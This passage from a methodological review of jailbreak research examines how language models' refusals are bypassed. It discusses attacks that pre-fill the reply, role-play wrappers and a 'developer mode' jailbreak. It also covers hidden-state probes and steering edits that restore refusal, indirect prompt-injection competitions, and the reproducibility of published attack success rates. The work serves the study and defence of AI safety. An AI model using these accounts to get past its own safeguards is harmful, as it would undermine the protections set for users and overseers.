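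A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a jailbreak will succeed. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) gives an example of a model complying with requests even though its hidden states encoded their harmfulness. The attack supplied the first few words of the model's reply, which cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe on the hidden states scored each request's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The harmful requests that the model now answered averaged 0.975, and harmless requests averaged 0.055. The attack couldn't have changed these scores, because the model computes the hidden states for the request before it reaches the reply.

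Probes can also suggest a false explanation. When Kwon measured the harm direction at the start of the reply, its value depended on which words were there, so a drop wasn't a clean measure of lost refusal. The value fell from 2.80 without the attack to 0.22 with it, which could suggest that the attack had suppressed the model's representation of harm. But it fell further, to −0.82, when the reply was made to open with an innocuous remark instead.

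To test whether a hidden state affects the reply, researchers edit it and let the model carry on. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αr

Here h is the hidden state, r is the direction and α is the strength of the edit. State replacement, also called activation patching, copies values recorded on one prompt into the model's run on another.

### What to compare an edit with

Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the attacked reply with the average state from harmful requests, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. The average state from harmless requests also restored refusal in 100% of cases, so the first result does not show that the missing harm signal caused the jailbreak to succeed. Either replacement disrupted the forced opening, after which the model went back to refusing.

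A narrower edit, which added only the harm direction, restored refusal in 48% of cases. Random directions of the same size restored it in 14% on average, so about 34 points were specific to the harm direction. But the 24 random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a researcher who tried only one could have found the harm direction anywhere from 48 points more effective to 12 points less effective. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusal in models that accept images, used only one random seed for its comparison and acknowledges this limitation.

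An edit can be tested fairly only on requests that weren't used to build it. Kwon used 260 requests to build a third edit from the average difference between the model's states when it refused and when it was under attack, then tested it on 100 others. The edit restored refusal in 74% of cases, compared with 0% for a random edit of the same size. On Phi-3-mini, which is from a different model family, the figures were 69% and 2%.

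These tests also need benign requests, because an edit that makes a model refuse everything would pass them. Kwon's third edit raised refusal of harmless requests under the attack only from 12% to 18%, and the replies stayed coherent. Adding the harm direction throughout the prompt and reply led to refusal of 40% of harmless requests, compared with 12% when it was added only in the reply.

The unedited model also needs a fresh run under the same settings as the edited model, so that the effect of a change in settings isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which is about replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, describes regenerating the unedited responses for this reason.

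Few studies include a further control, a model without safety training. Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening, and refusal rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. In the base version of the model, which had no safety training, the same edit cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. So the attack seems to work mostly because models continue whatever text they have begun, and much less because it disables a safety mechanism. Kwon tested only small models and one type of attack, and detected refusals by matching phrases, but the sequence of controls is worth copying.

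Even an edit that passes every control shows only that changing the model's internal state can change the reply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* points out that the unedited model may not normally use the edited direction to reach its decision.

### What role-play changes

In the half of their role-play study that examined the model's internals, Chowdhury and colleagues asked where in the prompt the difference between harmful and benign requests disappears. They measured this difference at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, which are the last ones it processes before generating text.

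At each place they subtracted the average hidden state for the benign counterparts from the average for the harmful requests. Call this contrast r for the plain requests and δ for the same requests inside a role-play wrapper. Their score is

Score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and 0 means no contrast remains along that direction. The table gives the range of scores across Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench, with each model's score averaged over the last quarter of its layers.

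| Outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal lost | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Refusal kept | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

Results on HarmBench showed the same pattern, which suggests that role-play leaves the model's representation of harm at the request largely intact and that the jailbreak takes effect later.

The models' architecture partly guarantees a high score at the request, because a token's hidden state can't depend on text that comes after it. Closing instructions placed after the request therefore can't change the states there. Where the answer begins, the score drops by about 70% even when the model still refuses. Only the further drop, from roughly 0.28 to 0.12, coincides with the model no longer refusing.

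The missing system message also affected this part of the study, but it probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and its scores follow the same pattern. A few of the groups in which refusal persisted were very small, but the gap remained when Chowdhury and colleagues dropped the small groups and used a common reference. The result is still only a correlation.

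#### Editing the start of the answer

To test causation, researchers edited the model's hidden states where the answer begins. In an exploratory search, some edits restored refusal in 100% of cases, but the researchers built and tested those edits on the same requests.

The later tests treated them separately. For prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, the researchers calculated the average change that the scenario made to the hidden states, then reversed that change on other requests. The results below are changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers, with each layer edited separately.

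| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The hidden states at this point clearly influence refusal. But the edit that did most against harmful compliance, on Gemma, also took refusal of benign requests from about 1% to 89%. It worked as a general switch for refusal and did not restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. (The benign replies didn't all get worse. With one of the wrappers, 82% of Gemma's unedited replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and many of the new refusals came with useful, safe advice.)

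In prompts with all three components, reversing the average change caused by the persona had a much smaller effect. Harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points on Gemma and 3.7 on Llama, and hardly changed on the two Qwen models. These results fit the doubts about the persona's effect in the prompt experiment.

#### Three attention heads

A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Chowdhury and colleagues used one wrapper and AdvBench requests to search Llama 3.1 8B for the heads that carry the scenario's effect, and settled on three heads in one layer. For each of 258 test requests, they recorded these heads' outputs without the scenario. They then ran the same request with the scenario, but used the recorded outputs for these heads at the point where the answer begins.

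Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), and refusal rose by 62.8. Of three random groups of heads from the same layer, one left harmful compliance almost unchanged and another raised it by 16.3 points. The third cut it by 37.2 points, but it included one of the three selected heads, so it was a poor control. Replacing the whole layer's attention output also cut harmful compliance by 37.2 points, less than the three selected heads did, presumably because some of the other heads have the opposite effect.

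Judging errors are unlikely to explain the result, since at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to change to erase it. However, at least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the search, so the researchers don't present this as an independent test.

They also made the reverse replacement, copying the heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it. Harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points, much less than it had fallen after the first replacement. The two replacements resemble the removal and addition tests for parts of a prompt. The scenario's effect depends heavily on these heads when the whole scenario is present, but their outputs alone reproduce only part of that effect. The asymmetry was larger for the closing instructions. Replacing the outputs of three heads in another layer cut harmful compliance by 29.5 points,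 and the reverse replacement raised it by 1.2 points.

Replacing the scenario heads raised refusal of benign counterparts by only 0.4 points, far less than steering did. That is encouraging, but few of Llama's benign replies under this wrapper were useful even before the edit, so there were few useful replies for it to damage.

The heads' function is unclear. One idea was that they distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying their outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, as the idea predicts. But copying between different wordings of the analysis instruction also lowered compliance by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another, so the heads respond to wording as well.

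The study also failed to find a pathway. The feed-forward part that carries much of the closing instructions' effect might work through the later heads. If so, holding those heads at their original outputs should weaken the effect of editing that part. Holding them fixed made no difference, while holding random heads fixed weakened the effect slightly. The study therefore identifies places where an edit changes the outcome, but not a route from the role-play text to the reply.

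### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. Strengthening it made models refuse even harmless requests. The finding encouraged the simple account that all jailbreaks succeed by weakening the same signal.

Later work suggests that models have more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, replies to incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. If there were only one refusal direction, all 11 would point nearly the same way. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was typically 0.4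 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had almost the same result. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The responses differed in style. Some directions produced talk of safety or the law, while others produced brief expressions of confusion.

At such strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so differences between the directions are hard to detect. But refusal of both kinds of prompt also rose together at lower strengths, and directions built from random internal features had much weaker effects. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core, with further features for particular topics and styles. This explains how the 2024 experiment could work although its account was incomplete, since an edit along one direction can control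 whether a model refuses without capturing how the model decides to.

### Whether jailbreaks share a cause

If all successful jailbreaks changed the same internal feature, a probe trained on some attack methods should recognise success with others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts on five open-weight models. The attempts came from applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (That makes 10,500; the other 300 may be the plain requests.)

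They trained probes on the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. When the training and test prompts came from the same methods, accuracy was over 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of training at a time, and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the omitted method was mostly under 70% and often worse than random guessing, but the probes transferred better on a Mistral model with no explicit safety training.

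Kirch and colleagues infer from their probes' failure on new methods that different attacks exploit different features. The failure does count against one simple feature that any probe would find, but it is weaker evidence against a common cause than it appears. Suppose one method succeeds on 80% of requests and another on 20%. A probe that only recognised the method would be right 80% of the time, but it would fail on a new method even if all the methods worked in the same way. Success rates did vary widely between methods, so the probes could have learned this shortcut. Training a probe to predict which requests succeed within a single method, then testing it on another method, would remove the shortcut. Kirch and colleagues also accept that a universal feature might exist that their probes can't detect.

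The researchers then used the probes to guide edits to the model. The defensive edits reduced harmful compliance, most of all with non-linear probes, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. The researchers kept only edits that barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. But they tested the edits on 100 plain requests rather than on the jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of the unedited model and a fine-tuned one, not with random edits of equal size. The results show that the features the probes found can influence compliance, but not that each attack succeeds by changing those features.

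These results are compatible with the shared core of refusal, because different attacks could affect different early computations that all feed into the same later one.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages can hide such differences. If half of an attack's successes came from weakening a concept related to harm and the other half from strengthening one related to programming, the average would show a moderate change in both, a pattern found in none of the individual cases.

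Kumar and Ahuja's *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* introduces LOCA, a method that searches for a small set of changes inside the model that would have made one particular jailbreak fail. LOCA requires both the plain request that the model refused and the jailbreak version that the model answered. It also requires a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

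The method pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request. For every token and concept, it estimates how far copying the plain request's value into the jailbreak would shift the model's first word toward the one that began the refusal. The estimate is

Estimated effect = (sensitivity of the first word to the concept) × (difference in the concept between the two prompts)

LOCA makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times. The recalculation matters because one change can alter the effect of the next, just as one component of a prompt can alter the effect of another.

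LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 9 to 12 in the other models, generally in later layers. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even with 20 changes. In Llama's middle layers, more of LOCA's changes were at the tokens after the request, where Chowdhury and colleagues made their edits.

In one example, the jailbreak told Llama that it was in developer mode. Two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a concept that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the jailbreak had both suppressed the signal of harm and made the request look like a programming task. A researcher could test this hypothesis by removing the wording about programming from the prompt. An average over all jailbreaks would be unlikely to produce such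 a specific hypothesis.

The explanation for an earlier layer of the same example is less clear. It took five changes, and the last strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the concept.

LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first token matches. This can be wrong because some jailbroken replies open with a refusal and then comply. In about 10% of eligible Llama pairs, the refused and jailbroken replies began with the same word. In a check of full replies to 50 jailbreaks, LOCA still did better than the earlier methods.

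A more serious difficulty is that pairing the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. If it hardly matters which word of the plain request supplies a value, the explanation can't depend on a close correspondence between the two texts. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most words in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. Copying the values from a harmless request instead would test that, and the same control overturned Kwon's first result. Several different sets of changes might also restore refusal in the same case, so the set that LOCA finds is sufficient but may not be the only explanation.

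## Observational studies of attack collections

An observational study needs only a collection of attacks and a record of which ones worked. It doesn't require the model's weights, as editing hidden states does, or someone to write control prompts, as a prompt experiment does. The researcher labels the features of each attack and looks for those that go with success, without changing any of them. Researchers can study thousands of attacks by real people this way, but the features vary together according to how the attackers combined them.

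### Longer prompts and easier tasks

The simplest such studies report a correlation. Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of the Agentic System*, plotted ASR against jailbreak prompt length for five models and found that ASR rose with length on all of them. They note that longer prompts have room for more context, more complicated commands and several kinds of deception. Long and short prompts therefore differ in content as well as length, and the researchers didn't adjust for this.

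An unadjusted correlation can have the wrong sign. The table gives invented results for 200 attacks from two families, where some of the attacks include a long background story.

| | With background story | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacks | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 14 of 20 succeed (70%) |
| Encoded requests | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) |
| All attacks | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) |

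Overall, attacks with a background story succeed more often than attacks without one, by 20 percentage points, but within each attack family they succeed less often, by 10 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall figure is misleading because most of the stories are in role-play attacks, which succeed more often with or without a story. Comparing attacks within each family solves the problem here, but only because the researcher recorded each attack's family and every family contains attacks with and without a story.

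In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 students to attack Minerva, a small Italian-English model, on nine tasks, and labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations by hand. The students chose their own techniques, which ended up unevenly spread across the tasks. They succeeded 48% of the time on one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, but only 13.6% of the time overall, so any technique that was popular on that task looked more effective than it was. When the researchers left the task out, the most effective combination of techniques was a well-known type of role-play prompt that nobody had tried on it. That combination had succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

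Successful conversations in this collection averaged 169 words, compared with 177 for all conversations, which goes against the correlation between greater length and success. But the counts include the model's replies, so they depend partly on whether the model refused. Experiments that vary prompt length avoid this problem.

### Learning a causal graph

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* goes further by trying to identify which features cause success. The researchers collected 100 templates, each with a blank for a request, and filled each one with 50 requests. They sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, three of them versions of Qwen, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They labelled the prompts for 37 features. They used fixed rules for countable features, such as length, and GPT-4o for others, such as whether the prompt gives someone a positive character.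 A language model sorted the replies into five overlapping types, including harmful answers, warnings and refusals.

An algorithm then learned a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Such graphs represent each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise:

xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of xⱼ, noiseⱼ)

The researchers first ruled out many arrows, such as those between features of different attack families. The algorithm gave each of the remaining 628 a weight and adjusted the weights to reproduce the data as closely as it could without allowing any loops. It then dropped the arrows with small weights, keeping 213.

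The five main "direct causes" of harmful answers were a positive character, a background task, the number of task steps, the amount of background information and the type of encryption. The same five were the main direct causes of warnings, and four of them were among the main direct causes of refusals. The lists can overlap because a feature can produce more harmful answers by preventing refusals. But the list for harmful answers doesn't show whether each feature makes them more or less likely.

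#### What the graph assumes

These arrows can be read as causes only if no unmeasured factor affects both a feature and the reply. Suppose people who give the model a positive character also tend to write more fluent templates, and only the fluency causes harmful answers. Fluency isn't one of the 37 features, so the algorithm would draw an arrow from the positive character to harmful answers.

The study tested every template with every request on every model, so no template could look effective because it got easier requests. Comparisons between whole templates are therefore fair, apart from errors in classifying the replies. But nobody assigned features to templates at random, so the evidence about the features' effects is observational.

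The labels also have to be correct. If GPT-4o often misses a feature that matters, the algorithm may attribute its effect to a related feature that is easier to label. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions of 12 methods for learning causal graphs, none of which allows for unmeasured common causes or measurement error. In the paper's simulations, methods from the same broad family as the one in the jailbreak study held up fairly well when the data violated such assumptions, though not when the researchers changed the scale of the variables. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tested methods also assume independent observations, and 35,000 attempts with 100 templates are not independent.

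#### How much 35,000 attempts are worth

If a feature is the same throughout a template, another attempt with that template provides little new information about the feature. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

Effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of attempts, m is the number per template (350) and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between templates. The 35,000 attempts are equivalent to about 490 independent ones if ρ is 0.2, and about 200 if ρ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, the number falls to 100, one for each template.

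The wording of an individual prompt can matter a great deal. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes a mixed model, the kind of regression that NIST recommends considering, in which every prompt and every participant has its own baseline. The variance between prompts was 3.67 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.43 between participants. So a prompt one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the odds of success of an average prompt with the same strategy, scenario and target model. When prompts vary this much, a feature that appears in only a few templates can look important because one of those templates is well written.

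With 37 features and 100 templates, there are also fewer than three templates per feature, and many of the features belong to one attack family. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) found similar bundling in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, a study of how 71 types of corporate action affected companies' accounts. The typical action coincided with another one 89% of the time, which makes separate effects hard to estimate. None of the seven causal discovery methods they tested was better than a simple correlation at picking out the effects that experts considered direct. Company accounts are very different from prompts, and the experts may have been wrong, so their results are only a warning about the methods.

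#### What the validation tests

To check the graph, the researchers shuffled the data so that the replies no longer matched the prompts' features, then ran the algorithm again. It found 78 arrows instead of 213. The two graphs differed by 135 changes, which is exactly 213 minus 78, so all 78 arrows must also have been in the original graph. They may be arrows between features, which shuffling the replies would not affect.

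This test shows that the algorithm picks up real associations in the data, but it can't distinguish causes from confounded associations, because shuffling destroys both. If fluency causes the harmful answers and a positive character merely accompanies it, shuffling will remove the link between the character and harmful answers just as it would remove a causal link.

The researchers also compared their graph with the results of two older algorithms. One found 174 arrows, all of them among the 213, and the other found 381, which included all 213. The 174 arrows that all three found are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But both older algorithms also assume that there are no unmeasured common causes, so all three could be wrong in the same way.

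Shuffling also lowered the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.81 to 0.66 for predicting the type of reply. But the system could predict replies well without identifying what causes them. The researchers split the attempts into 30,000 for training and 5,000 for validation, balancing the two sets by type of reply. Unless they also kept all of a template's attempts in the same set, about 50 of each template's 350 attempts would be used for validation, and the system could do well by recognising templates it had already seen. Validating on templates left out of training would test whether what the system learned about the features applies to new wordings.

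### Which attacks get into a collection

The templates in that study came partly from public sources, and people tend to publish attacks that worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this selection can be. It analysed a large competition in which participants hid instructions in material an AI agent reads. Collections of these attacks have the same selection problem, though they aren't jailbreaks in the sense used here. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the responses, submitted 67,634 for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, of which 2,679 went into a benchmark. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, but the benchmark contains only successes.

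A collection of successes can show how common a feature is among them, but not whether it helped. That requires knowing how common the feature was among all attempts:

Relative success rate = (successes with the feature / successes without it) ÷ (attempts with the feature / attempts without it)

Suppose 80% of the successful attacks in a collection use a persona. If 90% of all attempts used one, then attempts with a persona had 4/9 the success rate of those without, because the ratio of attacks with a persona to attacks without one is 4 to 1 among successes and 9 to 1 among all attempts.

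*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) catalogues the features of 200 successful prompts produced by an automatic optimiser, but cautions that the catalogue can't establish causes because many of the features occur together. In a check, one feature appeared in all 20 of the optimised prompts and in only 1 of 20 prompts from other methods. This shows that the feature is typical of the optimiser, but the researchers would have to look at prompts from the optimiser that failed to find out whether it is also typical of success.

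Keeping only successful attacks can also create associations between features. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with only a persona, 100 with only an encoded request, 100 with both and 100 with neither, and 45, 45, 50 and 5 succeed, respectively. Across all attempts, the two features are unrelated. Among the successes, 53% of attacks with a persona also have an encoded request, compared with 90% of those without a persona. Someone who saw only the successes would think that attackers use one feature instead of the other. If attackers did tend to combine the two, the same selection could hide that tendency.

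Attackers also adapt to the model they are attacking. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So a feature that is common in attacks on one model may be weak evidence of what works on another. The strategy with the highest success rate over all attempts also dropped out of the top three in the reruns, although the difference was only about 3 points.

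When attack variations are random, there may be no pattern in which ones succeed. In 2024, researchers sent models thousands of random variations of the same requests and found no clear features separating the successes from the failures.

### Ordinary conversations

Collections of everyday conversations avoid some of this selection because they include failed attacks and users who weren't attempting one. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered 2.2 million conversations from public datasets, including some from hacking events, and analysed 103,981 of them. They focused on the users' messages and compared successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary variety and how far a program could compress the text.

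With so many messages, even trivial differences were statistically significant, so they used a measure of effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X and Y are the values for a randomly chosen user message from each group. The researchers considered the effect negligible in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The largest effect was for length, with a δ of 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means a user's message in a successful jailbreak was longer than one in a normal conversation about 60% of the time. None of the measures showed more than a negligible difference between successful and failed attempts, which is the comparison that matters most for explaining success.

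The researchers conclude that real jailbreaks are about as complex as ordinary conversations, and that users seem unable to go beyond this level. This conclusion depends heavily on how they defined a jailbreak: they counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic toxicity score for the user was above 0.5, and as a success if the model's score was too. An exchange of insults could therefore count as a successful jailbreak, and a polite story that draws out dangerous instructions could count as an ordinary conversation. This method is most likely to miss attacks that disguise their purpose, which may well be more complex than the rest.

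The study is more convincing as a description of how toxicity changed over time. In one dataset, the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute this to model updates, which is plausible because the users' messages hardly changed.

### Choosing what to randomise

Observation is a good way to find out what attackers do, which an experimenter can't learn from prompts written in a laboratory. In the student collection, 331 of the 1,364 conversations used role-play, and in 240 of those the model had to act as a different AI. An experiment meant to reflect how people like these students use role-play should therefore include many prompts that ask the model to act as a different AI. The collection is better than guessing, but it comes from one course and one small model, so it is limited evidence about attacks elsewhere.

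Observational results can also suggest which features to test, such as the positive character and the number of task steps in the causal graph. A researcher could write 100 new templates and make four versions of each, one for each combination of positive character (present or absent) and number of steps (few or many), using neutral text to keep the length the same. The two features would then vary independently of each other and of the rest of the wording. This would test the causal links in the graph much more directly than another 35,000 attempts with the original templates.

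## How published jailbreak papers fare

A typical jailbreak paper introduces an attack and reports how often it succeeds. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these papers include a matched control, repeat their runs, give every arm the same budget, or check the judge's verdicts against human ratings.

The closest substitute is a comparison table in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026). It covers 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. According to the paper's text, 20 judge attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone, but the table shows 18. None measures how stable an attack's success is, and 13 compare their judge with human labels. The table has no columns for controls or budgets, and it mostly leaves out papers that introduce a single attack.

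Xu and colleagues propose a measure of stability that captures how much success rates differ between requests, not whether results repeat. They run an attack several times on each request, calculate each request's success rate p, and take the standard deviation of those rates, with lower values meaning more stable. An attack that works half the time on every request scores 0, the best possible value, even though each run can go either way. An attack that always works on half the requests and never on the rest scores 0.5, the worst possible value, even though repeating a request always gives the same result. Averaging p(1 − p) over the requests would measure how much runs differ, giving 0.25 for the first attack and 0 for the second.

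In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and 382 other papers on jailbreaks and two related problems, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Only 44% of the other papers had accessible code, and 39% of the benchmark repositories ran without modification. When code doesn't run, each team fixes it in its own way, so two papers that name the same benchmark may measure slightly different things.

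### Rebuilding thirty attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the best evidence on whether published success rates hold up. The team used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks, 22 using official code and 8 from the papers' text alone. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan and sent it back for corrections. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack in one of the settings from its paper, with the same requests, target model and parameters, and the same judge where practical.

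On average, the rebuilt attacks' ASR was 0.26 percentage points above the published figure. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a typical size of just under 6. Chance would produce differences of about that size in a small test. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.85 on each of 50 requests, two separate runs will differ by nearly 6 points on average. Among 30 such comparisons, a gap of 15 points or more wouldn't be surprising.

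The average is slightly too favorable because Fang and colleagues corrected errors in only one direction. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published result, another agent looked for faults and revised it, and they kept the revision if it scored at least as well. They did not do this for attacks that scored above the published result. The extra pass covered six attacks and cut their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small.

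The 30 attacks are also better documented than most. Nearly three quarters had usable official code, and all came from papers that reported results on one of two well-known request sets. Papers without code or with unusual request sets may be harder to reproduce.

Much of an attack's success may come from details that its paper never mentions, even when the paper credits a clever idea. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared a version rebuilt from the paper's text alone with one rebuilt from the text and the code. Adding the code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%, and raised it by 48.6 points for one multi-turn attack. Much of what the code supplied was default settings, retries, strict output formats and similar details. The usual difference is probably smaller, because they chose some of the five attacks after the rebuilt version had beaten the published result by a wide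 margin.

A reproduction can also fail because the attack was rebuilt poorly. When a different AI model wrote the plan for the same multi-turn attack, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no planning step, it was 94%.

#### What a matching number confirms

Reproducing an ASR confirms that the attack does about as well as reported under the original evaluation rules, but it doesn't test those rules. If the reproduction uses the same judge, it repeats that judge's mistakes. Fang and colleagues came very close to the published result for a fictional-scenario attack on GPT-4, with 42.0% against 41.6%. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of that attack on three smaller models, a trained classifier labeled none of 150 cases as successes, while a rubric-based judge labeled 56 as successes.

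The reproduction also tested only the past-tense attack, which succeeded 83.9% of the time, close to the published 88%. It left out the future-tense arm, which provides the evidence on whether tense matters.

#### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so the budgets were not equalised. On GPT-5.1 the average ASR was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, so one attack's failure on a model is little evidence that other attacks will fail on it.

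They then grouped the attacks by the form of the wrapper, and called this form "a primary driver" of success. Success averaged 66.0% for wrappers that use code or another structured format, 60.1% for stories and roles, and 39.3% for plain rewording. This observational comparison has the same problem as the causal graph in the previous section, because the attacks differ in much more than format. Only three use structured formats, and only three use rewording. According to the conference slides by Fang and colleagues, five of the six attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target model's replies also use stories or roles. Nobody can tell from these averages how much of those attacks' success is due to the story and how much to the revision.

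Small groups can also reverse a ranking. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variations had an average success rate of 50.9%, while those that learn from the model's replies averaged 26.8%. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the best way to search depends on the model, but the apparent advantage comes from a single method. Two of the five attacks that try independent variations are versions of that method, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average 23.5%.

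### Seventeen attacks and 160 questions

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models. They wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined these questions, which models often complied with when asked directly.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that many of the questions don't ask for anything forbidden. They compared the ten on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one question that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. Several asked whether the model could do a task but didn't name a candidate or a group of voters. Llama 3 responded to one of these, about writing campaign scripts, with a bland template. It refused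 the one clear violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

Ten questions from one lenient category can't show how many of the 160 are invalid. Direct requests in the illegal activities category succeeded only 3% of the time, so models do seem to refuse those questions.

Chu and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but their paper explains the high rates differently, as a failure of safety training. They suggest that annotators may have paid less attention to categories that seem less harmful, or that companies may have decided to keep their models useful. They also had two people check that every question broke the policy, without considering any answer. Measuring success this way is hard to defend, because a harmless answer to a badly chosen question counts as a jailbreak.

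The models already answer many of the questions when asked directly. This makes it hard to find out what an attack does, almost regardless of who is right about the policies. In six of the 16 categories, direct requests succeeded at least 78% of the time. The table separates these six from the other ten, using the published averages over models and attacks.

| Categories | Direct request, sent once | Average attack | Difference |
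|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with low direct success (3% to 34%) | 15% | 46% | +31 points |
| Six with high direct success (78% to 94%) | 85% | 67% | −18 points |
| All 16 | 41% | 54% | +13 points |

The average attack's overall gain of 13 points combines a large increase in compliance on questions that models tend to refuse with a large decrease on questions they tend to answer. Chu and colleagues suggest that models with strong safety training recognise familiar jailbreak text and refuse it whatever the question. They also note that some models fail to understand encoded or translated prompts. On Llama 3.1, ten of the 17 attacks did worse than asking the question directly. Researchers would learn little about how wrappers work from the six lenient categories, except how they backfire.

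#### A strong result for an attack without a wrapper

One of the 17 attacks leaves the question unchanged and collects 50 responses under different generation settings. On the five open-weight models where it was tested, it succeeded on 68% of the questions, compared with 40% for the direct request sent once. Only two of the 16 attacks that change the prompt did better on those models.

The attacks that search for a prompt could modify it up to 50 times per question, while fixed templates, such as encoding the question, involved no search. When a search method scores higher than a template, the difference therefore partly reflects the number of attempts.

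#### Ablations that remove nothing

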